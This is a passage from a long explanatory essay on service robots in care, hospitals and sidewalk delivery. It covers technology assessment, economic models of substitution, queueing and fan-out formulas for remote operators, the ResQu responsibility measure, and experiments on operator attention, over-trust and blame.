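The experts also wanted robots in care to remain tools. They argued that only people can care for other people responsibly, and that a home that replaces its human carers with robots treats its residents as objects. More generally, they proposed to understand robotics "only as tool or means for human purposes", in the translation by Funk, a philosopher of technology. They supported this by distinguishing technical autonomy, a machine's ability to steer and act within a certain range of movement, from a person's autonomy to adopt aims and act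 on reasons, which no robot of the time could do.

As the medication robot shows, calling a robot a tool doesn't settle who controls it. The rule is more useful as a limit on staffing, under which a care home may use a robot to help a carer but not to replace one.

The Swiss study *Die Verselbständigung des Computers* (2008), the source of Schulz-Schaeffer's kinds of autonomy, examines computers that adapt to new circumstances without reprogramming. Its chapter on liability notes that people are at fault only if they took less care than the situation objectively required. A careful programmer may therefore not be liable for harm caused by a computer's unexpected behaviour, so the study also considers liability without fault. Its editors advise attention to jobs, the limits of rationalisation in care and education, and the legal effects of machines that decide for themselves.

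Schulz-Schaeffer also warned that what looks like a technical constraint is often a social one, which fits service robots well. The Seoul café worker had to open the lid quickly because a company had chosen to time her. He added that closely linked systems can behave unpredictably as a whole even if people can control them in principle.

### Substitution and cooperation

In early factory automation, engineers broke the work into steps, gave machines every step they could automate and left the rest to people. If a robot could insert a screw but not tighten it, a worker spent the day tightening screws. *Service Robotics and Human Labor* (Decker, Fischer and Ott, 2017) examines what happens when robots move into services, where the usual promise is that they will cooperate with people instead of replacing them.

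Their economic argument starts with a robot and a worker who can do exactly the same job. As a company automates more of the work, its wage bill falls and its spending on robots rises. The mix is cheapest when one more step of automation would cost as much as it saves in wages. In their example, the cheapest mix is partial automation, and it shifts towards more automation when robots get cheaper or wages rise.

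Cooperation needs a richer model. The authors use a production function, a formula that turns quantities of labour and machines into a quantity of output:

Y = A · H^α · [a · (b · R^θ + (1 − b) · L^θ)^(ρ/θ) + (1 − a) · M^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ)

Y is output, R is the quantity of robots, and H, M and L are high-, medium- and low-skilled labour. A is general productivity, α lies between 0 and 1, and a and b are weights. The parameter θ sets how easily robots replace low-skilled workers, and ρ sets how easily robots and low-skilled workers together replace medium-skilled ones. For both parameters, values between 0 and 1 mean that the inputs are substitutes, and negative values mean that they complement each other.

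If θ is 1, the inner bracket becomes a plain weighted sum, so a company can swap porters for robots at a fixed rate and use whichever is cheaper. If θ is far below zero, another robot adds little without another worker beside it, as with a lifting device that needs a carer to position the patient. Highly skilled labour is outside the square brackets, so more robots always make an additional highly skilled worker more productive. The formula assumes this effect, and the paper gives no estimates of θ or ρ for any actual service robot.

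Decker and colleagues (2017) also consider which tasks suit robots. A washing machine is better at laundry than a robot, because the task hardly varies, while looking after toddlers varies too much for a robot. Between these extremes are tasks that strain people's backs, keep them up at night or exceed the strength of an old or ill person. Decker and colleagues would give robots those tasks and keep service staff in control of decisions. Otherwise, they expect an "automation paradox" in which people spend normal hours on mentally draining routine, then suddenly have to make a difficult decision that they no longer know how to make.

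Economists and work scientists both call this relationship complementary, but they mean different things. To an economist, a robot complements a nurse if she gets more done with it. To a work scientist, it complements her if it takes over what she does badly or with difficulty and leaves her the parts that use her skill. A robot could easily meet only the economist's definition, by letting one nurse serve twice as many patients while she spends her shift answering its alerts. Cooperation doesn't protect jobs either. According to the assessment, half the jobs in a service could disappear if people and robots together work more efficiently.

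The group changed its mind about whose jobs are at risk. In 2012, Ingrid Ott, the economist among the three authors, expected robots to replace mainly low-skilled workers and to create more jobs than they destroyed. By 2017, she and her co-authors thought low-skilled labour was too cheap for robots to compete with, so people with a medium level of education would come under pressure. The delivery robots in Seoul fit the earlier forecast better, since they do the work of motorcycle riders. But they need field operators nearby, so they don't show that a robot is cheaper than a rider.

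### A hospital transport robot

Suppose a hospital's porters now carry linen, meals and medicines from the basement to the wards, and the hospital wants wheeled robots to do this work. The robots would travel by lift, stop when something blocks the way and call a dispatcher, who watches them all on a screen.

Decker's 2022 slides provide a quick first test of whether a robot could replace a person, covering technical, economic, legal and ethical replaceability in turn. They use Casero, a driverless transport vehicle, to illustrate the economic question. A robot can meet one criterion but not another, as when software may read an X-ray as well as a doctor does but the law still requires a doctor's decision.

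The group first has to define the system. Here it should include the lifts, the doors, the dispatcher's screen and the nurse who unloads, because the robot can't finish a delivery without them. The context is mixed because nurses and porters can get training but visitors can't, and a patient who has just woken from an anaesthetic can't be expected to learn how a robot gives way.

The engineer would write a checklist for a successful delivery: the right load reaches the right ward on time, and the robot does not block a bed or damage a door. She would then ask what happens when a delivery fails. A robot that detects it is stuck can call for help, but it may report success after delivering insulin to the wrong ward.

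The economist would compare the robots' price with the porters' wages, and add the cost of new doors and lift controls. He would also ask who gets the savings. If the transport department cuts ten hours of portering and the nurses spend eight more hours unloading, the department records a ten-hour saving, but the hospital saves two hours at most. The nurses' time probably also costs more per hour than the porters' time it replaces.

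A lawyer assessing a hospital robot that carries medicines would ask who pays if a visitor trips over it, and who must check the medicines at each end of the trip. Very strict duties may stop the hospital from buying robots at all, but if the duties are too lax, a few accidents could turn staff and patients against the robots.

The psychologist would look at what is left for people to do. A porter who pushes a cart also notices that a patient in the corridor looks pale, and tells the ward that the lift is out of order. These tasks may not be in his job description, so they are easily lost when a robot takes over the cart. The psychologist would also ask whether the robot is allowed to correct a nurse, for instance by not leaving when it registers a drawer as open.

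The ethicist would ask whether patients lose company they value, what the cameras record and who can refuse a robot. A patient can plausibly refuse one at her bedside but hardly one in the corridor, because that would stop deliveries to everybody else. The ethicist might therefore recommend that robots go no further than the nurses' station.

The conflict between efficiency and oversight is clearest in the dispatcher's work. If one dispatcher watches four robots, supervising each robot costs a quarter of a wage, and each can have up to 15 minutes of attention an hour. With twenty robots, the cost per robot falls to a twentieth of a wage and the attention to three minutes. The most economical arrangement is therefore close to the worst one from a psychologist's point of view, particularly if a broken lift makes several robots call at once.

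More screens may not help people control service robots, because people can become less able to intervene as their links with machines become more numerous and complex. Moniz (2013) makes this point in *Robots and humans as co-workers?*, a paper mainly about factories, but it applies here too. An emergency stop isn't enough either, because a robot stopped in front of a lift can hold up a patient on the way to surgery. Decker's slides quote a German expert forum that in 2017 called for handovers in both directions to be transparent, follow clear rules and suit the situation.

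The hospital may also have to decide whether to believe the robot's record or an employee, for example when the record shows a delivery at ten past two and the nurse says that the drawer was empty. *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen?* (Decker 2022), a review essay, describes a creeping reversal of the burden of proof, in which a person who disagrees with the machine has to justify the disagreement. Decker is writing about doctors and X-ray software, but a nurse has less standing than a doctor and less time to argue. The 2001 study proposed that the law put the burden on the robot's owner, but in everyday work it may fall on the employee.

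A reasonable joint recommendation would be for the hospital to start with linen deliveries, where a mistake does little harm, and to keep the robots out of public corridors during visiting hours. A nurse would confirm every medicine delivery, and the hospital would include the nurse's time in the cost of the robots. Before assigning more robots to each dispatcher, the hospital would block a lift at the busiest time of day and measure how long the last robot in the queue waited.

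### Two structured tools

A group of experts may overlook problems, and two structured tools reduce that risk. One is MEESTAR, which the German ethicist Arne Manzeschke and colleagues developed for technology that assists older people. It guides a discussion along three axes. Participants consider care, autonomy, safety, justice, privacy, participation and people's understanding of themselves, each for the individual, the organisation and society. They then rate each problem on a four-step scale from harmless to unacceptable.

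BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution published in 2016, uses a method from safety engineering. Designers look for ethical hazards, which are possible sources of ethical harm such as deception, loss of trust or a learning system that exceeds its remit. They estimate the risk, choose a measure to reduce it and decide how to check that the measure works. The standard covers robots in general and includes commercial and environmental hazards.

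In the hospital, a MEESTAR workshop would probably show that the robots help the transport department but burden the nurses, because participants must consider individuals and the organisation separately. They might rate this problem as sensitive but manageable for the hospital. A designer using BS 8611 would be more likely to list staff's excessive trust in the delivery record as a hazard, add a confirmation step and test whether nurses look into the drawer before pressing the button.

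MEESTAR is better for deciding whether a care home should adopt the technology at all, because its scale includes a rating that clearly rejects it. BS 8611 is better for improving a robot that someone has already decided to build. With either tool, users must judge for themselves how serious a harm is, so two workshops could rate the same robot differently, and a designer under pressure to deliver can estimate every risk as low.

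### Objections and replies

Experts often assess prototypes. Robert and Linda Sparrow objected in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that commercial care robots would have to be far more robust, reliable and affordable than laboratory tests reveal. Engineers also accompany prototypes and quietly fix problems. Assessors reply that they should study particular robots in particular places, and Decker and colleagues (2017) concluded that no general assessment of service robots is possible. This conclusion is sound, but it only partly answers the objection, which still applies to a detailed study of a prototype in one hospital. The hospital would need to repeat the assessment after the engineers have left.

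David Collingridge described a deeper problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when people don't yet know its effects, and hard to change by the time they do. Two responses are to assess the technology continuously during development and to keep decisions reversible. In a 2017 talk, Decker considered this for learning robots, which may surprise even the experts who built them. A maker could allow learning only in the laboratory, or let the robot learn in the background and have technicians review the results at the next service before they take effect. The second option would let a medication robot adapt to its user without suddenly changing its behaviour, but it works only if the technicians can tell which learned changes are good.

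Another objection to the veto is that it assumes the patient can understand the choice. A person with dementia may agree in the morning, resist in the afternoon and remember neither. Giving the veto to relatives doesn't solve this, because they may want something different from what the patient wants. Decker's 2017 talk describes this conflict in dementia care: relatives want the best therapy with the greatest safety, professional carers want good therapy but are short of time, and people with dementia want to live independently and feel patronised.

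His project group began with those needs. Researchers observed a care home for ten days, interviewed residents and managers, and held group discussions with carers and relatives. Experts proposed technology only after this, and everyone involved in the care had to find it acceptable. This requirement gives more weight to a resident who can't argue her case, but it also means that a nervous relative could block a robot the resident enjoys. For people with dementia, it seems safer to treat visible distress as a refusal each time it occurs, even if someone signed a consent form earlier.

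Critics also object that experts speak for people whose work they have never done. The usual response is to run trials in which staff and residents help shape the robot, as in the German project WimiCare. Experts are still needed to assess effects that no single participant can see, such as savings and costs that fall on different departments.

### What the early studies got right

The 2011 framework was right that a robot's surroundings matter. In his 2022 essay, Decker writes that service robots had succeeded in surgery and logistics, which together made up about 90 percent of the market by value in 2019. An operating theatre or a warehouse can be arranged around the machine, almost like a factory. Care homes and hospitals as a whole are much less uniform, and assistance robots for older people were still mostly a subject of publicly funded research.

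Sidewalk delivery robots fit this explanation only in part. Their operators can't rebuild the street as a factory owner would adapt a building, but they adapt the robot's territory by choosing its routes. The 2011 assessment predicted that robots would meet untrained third parties, but treated them mainly as people to protect. It did not predict that companies would ask passers-by for help.

Remote supervision was less of a surprise. Ott wrote in 2012 that even robots working alone usually had somebody watching at a control unit, sometimes a remote one. But the 2011 framework includes no question about how many robots that person can watch. It is mostly based on one user with one machine, while the economics of today's fleets depend on one person looking after many.

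## Formal models of supervision and responsibility

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can serve fan-out. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula for it in the early 2000s:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. Suppose a delivery robot runs alone for 40 minutes and then needs one minute of help. While it runs alone, the operator can help 40 other robots for a minute each, so the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can supervise, is 41.

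A company can raise fan-out by making its robots more independent or by helping them faster. Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time gives a fan-out of 81. But somebody has to decide what "acceptably" means. If the company decides that a robot may stand at a blocked ramp for five minutes, neglect time and fan-out both rise, even though the robot has not improved.

A fan-out of 41 is possible only if the robots need help one after another, without overlap. It does not include the time robots spend waiting when calls overlap, or switching time, which the operator needs to work out where the next robot is and what has gone wrong. If switching takes half a minute, each call takes 90 seconds and the fan-out falls to about 27.

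### Waiting for the operator

The simplest queue has one operator and calls that arrive at random. Call lengths vary, and the operator answers in order of arrival. If s is the average length of a call and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy, then:

ρ = number of robots × s / average time between one robot's calls

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

If each robot again needs one minute of help every 40 minutes, an operator with 20 robots is busy half the time, and the average wait is one minute. With 36 robots, the operator is busy 90 percent of the time, and the average wait is nine minutes. The wait grows much faster than the fleet because an operator with little spare time takes a long time to clear a backlog.

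This formula overestimates the wait in a real fleet. It uses the same call rate however many robots are already stuck, but a robot waiting for help can't call again. Allowing for this reduces the average wait to about 47 seconds with 20 robots and about three minutes with 36.

Switching between robots and simultaneous calls, by contrast, lengthen the wait. In the simple queue with 20 robots, adding half a minute of switching to each call raises the average wait from one minute to four and a half. If a downpour stops ten robots at once and each needs a minute of help, the last one waits nine minutes, even if the operator was idle when the rain began.

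A company can shorten the wait without hiring anyone by letting two operators share one line of calls. With 40 robots between them, the average wait falls from one minute to about 20 seconds, because one operator can help while the other is on a long call. But each operator must then know twice as many robots and streets, so switching may take longer.

The average wait is also a poor measure of danger. In the simple queue with 20 robots, half the calls are answered immediately, but 39 percent wait more than 30 seconds. A wait that long is harmless on a wide sidewalk, but if the robot is on a crossing, the lights may change before it gets an answer.

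The company could answer calls from robots on road crossings first. If these calls are rare, their average wait with 36 robots falls from nine minutes to 54 seconds, which is still far too long in the middle of a road. Some wait remains because the operator has to finish the current call, unless the software lets the operator drop it. Having the robot request help before it leaves the kerb is safer, but this doesn't help a robot that breaks down halfway across.

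### Measuring a person's share

An operator who answers quickly may still make no difference. If the operator confirms every crossing that the software proposes, the robot makes the same crossings it would have made without an operator. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes. The measure covers only causal responsibility, not blame or liability.

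Suppose someone knows everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. If they can then predict the final action perfectly, the person in the system added nothing. Any uncertainty that remains comes from the person. The general formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the whole system carries out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". For any variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible value. The result is 0 if the automation completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of it.

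The formula becomes simpler when the software makes one of two recommendations, Y, and the person makes the final choice between two actions, X:

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the recommendation and the choice together.

Suppose a robot at a kerb has software that recommends crossing half the time and waiting the other half, and its operator follows either recommendation nine times out of ten. The four combinations of recommendation and choice then have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so H(X,Y) = 1.469 bits. H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit because X and Y each have two equally likely values. The operator's share is therefore (1.469 − 1) / 1, or about 47 percent. If the operator follows the software 99 times out of 100, the share drops to 8 percent.

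Someone who overrules the software one time in ten has almost half the responsibility because entropy measures how unpredictable the person is, not whether the person is right. An operator who overruled one recommendation in ten at random would also score 47 percent, and one who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100 percent. A high share is therefore no evidence of good oversight, although a share near zero is a good reason to doubt that the person is overseeing the software at all.

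In their own calculations, Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming a rational person who makes the best use of all the information. The person's share then depends mainly on sensitivity, which is how well the person and the automation can each tell the two kinds of case apart. When the automation is set to favor the outcomes the person wants, the person's share is below 20 percent if the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive.

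The operator's share of responsibility rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. For example, a company might set its software to cross promptly, while the operator cares most about avoiding a collision. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the automation is three times as sensitive as the person, but their thresholds for acting differ more than tenfold. A rational person then relies less on the automation, and the person's share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

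In an example involving an autonomous weapon, Douer and Meyer found that the operator's share of responsibility can be the same whether the operator has to approve each action or can only veto it. This result does not account for time. When robots queue for an operator's attention, a robot that needs approval waits at the kerb until the operator is free, while one that the operator can only veto sets off while the operator is still helping another robot.

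### Tests with students and a dairy

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items, which were longer on average than intact ones. A red or green signal showed whether an automated classifier had labeled the item defective or intact. The students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

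The researchers made the task harder for half the students by making the lengths of intact and defective items overlap more. Each student worked through 100 items with a classifier that was right 69 percent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 percent of the time. The researchers calculated each student's share from the actual decisions.

| Student's own ability | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share |
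|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the direction of every difference, and most of its numbers were fairly close. The exception was weak inspectors with a good classifier, who had almost four times the share they should have had. They overestimated themselves and overruled the classifier so often that the two together did worse than the classifier would have done alone. More human involvement made the result worse in this case, which is a problem for using the share as a target.

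The students' ratings of their own contribution followed roughly the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, the weaker inspectors rated theirs 4.3 with the less accurate classifier and 2.5 with the accurate one. These ratings depended more on how good the students thought the classifier was than on how much they had actually contributed.

A second experiment, with 30 students, tested the prediction about different priorities. All of them had low ability and an accurate classifier, but one version of the classifier caught nearly every defect but also raised many false alarms. The model predicts that this change alone raises a person's share from 12 to 73 percent. Across the two experiments, its predictions correlated strongly with both the measured shares and the students' ratings.

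*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli dairy. A mistake there can ruin a tank of milk, while a student who misjudges a rectangle loses only points. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. The dairy's 30 tanks produce nearly 3,900 correct alerts a month, but about once a month a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty.

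An operator with doubts can climb up and check, but this takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production if the tank really is empty. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty nine times out of ten. Even if an operator thinks the tank is full, the chance that it is empty is 99.8 percent. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking. The best policy is to always obey the alert, so the operator's share of responsibility is zero.

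The researchers then asked five people at the dairy how responsible an operator was for ruining 2,000 litres of milk by obeying a false alert. The control-room operator among them assigned little responsibility, while the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all assigned a lot. Five people are too few to show how common this pattern is, but it looks like the start of a moral crumple zone.

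This result depends on which options the modeller includes, however. The model gave the operator only two, flushing or climbing. In this scenario the supervisor had filled the tank himself half an hour earlier, and he reasonably said the operator should have called him. A phone call costing less than 11 shekels in working time would have been worth making whenever the operator had doubts, and the operator's share would then no longer have been zero.

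### The price of a remote operator

*CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the navigation software of delivery robots, assigns dollar costs to mishaps. A simulated robot carries popcorn through a city. It earns $3.49 for each delivery that arrives intact and on time, and incurs costs for electricity, refunds, repairs, damaged property and injured pedestrians. In the 2026 version, all seven navigation programs lost money. The program with the smallest loss, $15.75 a run, moved at seven centimetres a second and never completed a delivery.

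The benchmark includes human help only when someone has to go out and rescue the robot. Each rescue costs about $32.88 in repairs, plus a refund of the $3.49 delivery fee. The repair figure is based on the robot's price, a typical maintenance rate and the number of rescues reported by Serve Robotics, an American delivery company. It doesn't include the wages of the employee who fetches the robot.

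*CostNav* leaves the cost of remote help out of this calculation, although it lists an operator's wage of $24 an hour, four robots per operator and a need for remote help in 80 percent of deliveries. The 80 percent figure appears to be a misreading of the filing that the benchmark cites, in which Serve estimates that its robots navigate over 80 percent of their environment autonomously.

Its wage and average delivery time of 22 minutes are still useful for a rough calculation. The table combines them with the assumed one minute of help every 40 minutes. The actual number of robots per operator varies widely between companies.

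| Robots per operator | Operator's wage per delivery | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, finite fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.20 | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 20 | $0.44 | 1 minute | 47 seconds |
| 36 | $0.24 | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

Going from four robots to 20 saves $1.76 per delivery, about half the fee, and adds less than a minute to the average wait. Going from 20 to 36 saves only another 20 cents and adds at least two minutes to each wait. The company keeps the 20 cents, while customers and people on the sidewalk bear most of the burden of waiting.

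Whether those 20 cents are worth it also depends on the cost assigned to an injury. CostNav multiplies the cost of injuries in car crashes by the ratio of the robot's weight to a vehicle's, about 1 percent, which reduces the cost of a serious injury from $261,200 to about $2,900. But a broken leg costs the same to treat whatever the robot weighs, so a lighter robot should cause fewer serious injuries without lowering the cost of each one.

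At the lower price per serious injury, the saving from 16 more robots per operator would cover the cost of one additional injury in every 15,000 deliveries, or one in about 1.3 million at the full price. These models can't be used to estimate how many injuries the extra robots would cause, because CostNav's simulated collision rate isn't calibrated against real deployments and the queueing model doesn't include accidents.

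The costs in CostNav's small outdoor test of a real robot include the plants and the fence it hit, but not the human safety operator. The robot completed five of its eight trips. In two of the other three, the operator stopped it during a collision, and the benchmark estimated how hard the impact would have been without this help.

### What the models assume about attention

The fan-out and queueing models treat an operator's attention as constant. In both, an operator who has been idle for half an hour responds as quickly as one who has just finished a call, and the last call of a shift takes no longer than the first. This may well be false, since people are poor at watching machines that rarely fail.

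The queue also includes only robots that ask for help. To catch one that misreads a red light, an operator has to be looking at its screen at that moment. In the simple queue, an operator with 20 robots has 30 minutes an hour free from calls, or 90 seconds for each robot. With 36 robots, the operator has six minutes, or ten seconds each. These are upper limits, because they assume that the operator spends all of the free time checking screens.

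ResQu assumes that people's abilities stay the same and that they know how accurate the automation is. The students nearly met these conditions because each item stayed on the screen for 30 seconds and they had nothing else to do, but a remote operator may have other calls waiting. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their calculation leaves out workload, stamina and stress, all of which are likely to change when a company gives an operator 16 more robots.

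## Experiments on supervising and blaming robots

Psychologists have run laboratory experiments, mostly with simulated cars, aircraft and robots, to test whether operators stay as alert as the queueing models assume. In other experiments, researchers have studied whom people blame when a machine fails. Both questions matter to a company that puts one person in charge of twenty robots, because the company relies on that person to catch mistakes and others may blame them for missing one.

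### Losing track of a machine that works

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. A courier riding through traffic maintains it without trying, because riding requires watching the road. A remote operator who hasn't dealt with a robot for half an hour has to build that awareness from scratch. The operator must notice the alert, work out what it is about, look around through the camera, choose an action and check that the robot is moving safely again. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of drivers, divides a takeover into similar steps and treats the time to the first response as an incomplete measure of how well the takeover went.

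Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty people have in taking back control from automation. One cause is complacency, where people expect the automation to work and don't check whether it does. Another is automation bias, where they blindly rely on what it does. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) traces both to over-trust. It also describes a "lumberjack" effect, named after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. More automation improves routine work but makes people worse at handling failures, which is close to Endsley's automation conundrum.

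In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) measured how waiting affects a supervisor. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. After each wait of 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and the volunteers had to judge whether the change followed a rule.

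Longer waits made the volunteers slower but no less accurate, and they were right about 90 percent of the time. The slowdown between the shortest and longest waits was about a quarter of a second, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.4 seconds. A delivery robot at its usual speed travels about 45 centimetres in a quarter of a second.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because a remote operator may wait much longer than a minute and a half. Ficarella and colleagues also left out the trials in which a volunteer gave no response, about a tenth of the total. Those trials may include the failures that matter most, since a robot in the middle of a road is in more danger from an operator who misses a problem than from one who reacts slightly late.

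The volunteers' eyes also moved less during long waits. A classifier that used these eye movements to predict whether the next response would be slow or fast was right at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An employer could hardly use it to tell when an operator had stopped paying attention.

Quiet periods aren't necessarily restful either. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers taking over from automation, workload ratings, skin responses and brain measurements all suggested that watching without any other task requires attention. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* includes a survey of professional driverless-taxi testers, 43.8 percent of whom felt bored and tired after an hour. This is a reason not to treat an operator's time between calls as a break, as a company might if it counted only busy minutes,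 although feeling tired does not prove that the testers performed worse.

### Following a faulty robot out of a fire

The best-known experiment on over-trust in robots studied people who were following a robot rather than supervising it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For half the participants in the main experiment, the robot performed badly on the way.

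Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a robot whose mistakes included going into the wrong room and circling twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, not towards the doorway with exit signs that they had come in by. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot.

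The researchers also tested other failures. Altogether, 42 people took part, most of them students. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The result does not prove that people will follow any robot into danger. Even if about one person in ten would refuse, a sample of 26 could contain none of them. In the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, so following it wasn't clearly a mistake. The volunteers also knew they were in a study. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, acknowledges that this makes it hard to stage a convincing emergency. Someone who suspects the fire is fake may follow the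 robot because they trust the university not to hurt them.

In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Robinette and colleagues suggest that participants under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. If so, the experiment is more relevant to a hurried nurse who accepts a robot's delivery record without opening the drawer than to an operator with nothing else to do.

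### How many robots one person can watch

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. They vary partly because most experiments combined watching with intervening, so the estimates depended on how long each intervention took. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) tested watching on its own. Twenty-four people, whom Coventry University describes as experienced drivers, watched between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry. Their only job was to spot vehicles that might need help and pass them to another operator.

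Situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. The participants could handle nine for a while without a significant drop in performance, although a modest drop could go undetected in a sample of 24. With only three vehicles, they started to micromanage and handed over vehicles that didn't need help. Fewer robots per person is therefore not always better, contrary to what the queueing models suggest.

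Delivery companies report about twenty robots per operator, well above this range. Twenty may still be manageable, because those operators mainly answer alerts, while the participants in Coventry had to find the problems themselves. But some mistakes, such as misreading a red light, trigger no alert. Operators have to find those themselves, as the participants did, while watching about three times as many robots.

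An operator is also unlikely to notice a mistake that looks like normal operation, such as a robot rolling calmly into a crossing. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) list four things that affect whether a supervisor looks at part of a screen: how much it stands out, how likely something is to happen there, how valuable it is to look and how much effort looking takes. They tracked people's eyes during a video of two robots at work, then asked them why they had looked where they did. Gaze patterns differed between people and between scenes, so a screen layout that helps one operator may distract another.

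Intervening is more demanding than watching. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated automated cars through road works. One to four cars asked for help at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with all of them. As the number of cars rose, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Their average workload rating on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one car to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Each car also strayed about 25 percent further from the middle of its lane with four requests than with one.

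The method of giving instructions mattered as much as the number of cars. Participants could draw a path with the mouse, place points for the car to follow, or choose from up to three paths that the software suggested. Participants who didn't zoom out had to draw at least ten paths or place seven sets of points to get a car through the road works, but had to make only three choices from the software's list. Average workload was 9.7 for drawing, 8.0 for placing points and 6.1 for choosing. With four cars, participants who had to draw paths missed far more requests.

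A company that wants more robots per operator would therefore let the software suggest the answers. In Douer and Meyer's terms, this could leave the operator with a small share of causal responsibility.

The 23 participants were 24 years old on average, played video games for about 13 hours a week and had no experience of remote control. Trained operators would presumably miss fewer requests, but they also work whole shifts and cope with video delays, which Colley and colleagues deliberately left out. The number four is therefore of little use as a staffing limit. The increase in workload is more likely to apply to trained operators too, because an operator can still guide only one vehicle at a time.

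### Knowing when to step in

An operator can also do harm by helping too early. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people (11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of robotics and five with experience) to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel networks. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to go. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and measured how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

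Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups, usually because the robot had stopped or come close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to free itself. Expertise explained about 10 percent of the variation in timing after allowing for the other factors, and the choice of tunnel explained about 31 percent. The robot covered no more ground with a novice's help than it did alone, but it covered more with help from the other two groups.

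Novices nonetheless rated their confidence highest, at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the people in between. Only 19 participants answered this question. Jiang and colleagues also seem to have analysed each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Because only five participants were experienced, the study is better evidence that early help can be useless than of what experts do.

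Late in the run in one tunnel, the robot reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. The robot was not stuck, and only a few people noticed the mistake and corrected it. The robot did better alone than with human help. Most participants said afterwards that they would prefer the robot to ask for help, but that would not have worked here because the robot had not detected a problem.

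*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compares robots that decide when to switch control between themselves and the operator with robots that leave this decision to the operator. In a simulated office, participants alternated between steering the robot and monitoring it while also doing a second task. They worked more efficiently and reported less workload when the robot started the switch, but were more aware of the situation when they started it themselves.

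Awareness here means how aware people felt. Such ratings should be treated with care, because students overestimated themselves relative to Douer and Meyer's classifier. The trade-off is still plausible, because an operator who ignores a robot until it calls knows less about it.

### Whom people blame when a robot fails

Experiments on blame began with *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), which drew on observations of a hospital delivery robot much like today's hospital carts. Its laboratory experiment varied how autonomous the robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot any less.

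Furlough and colleagues later compared how much people blamed a robot, a human and environmental factors. According to Stedtler and Leventi's summary in *Who is responsible?* (2025), participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as the environment, and an autonomous robot almost as much as the human.

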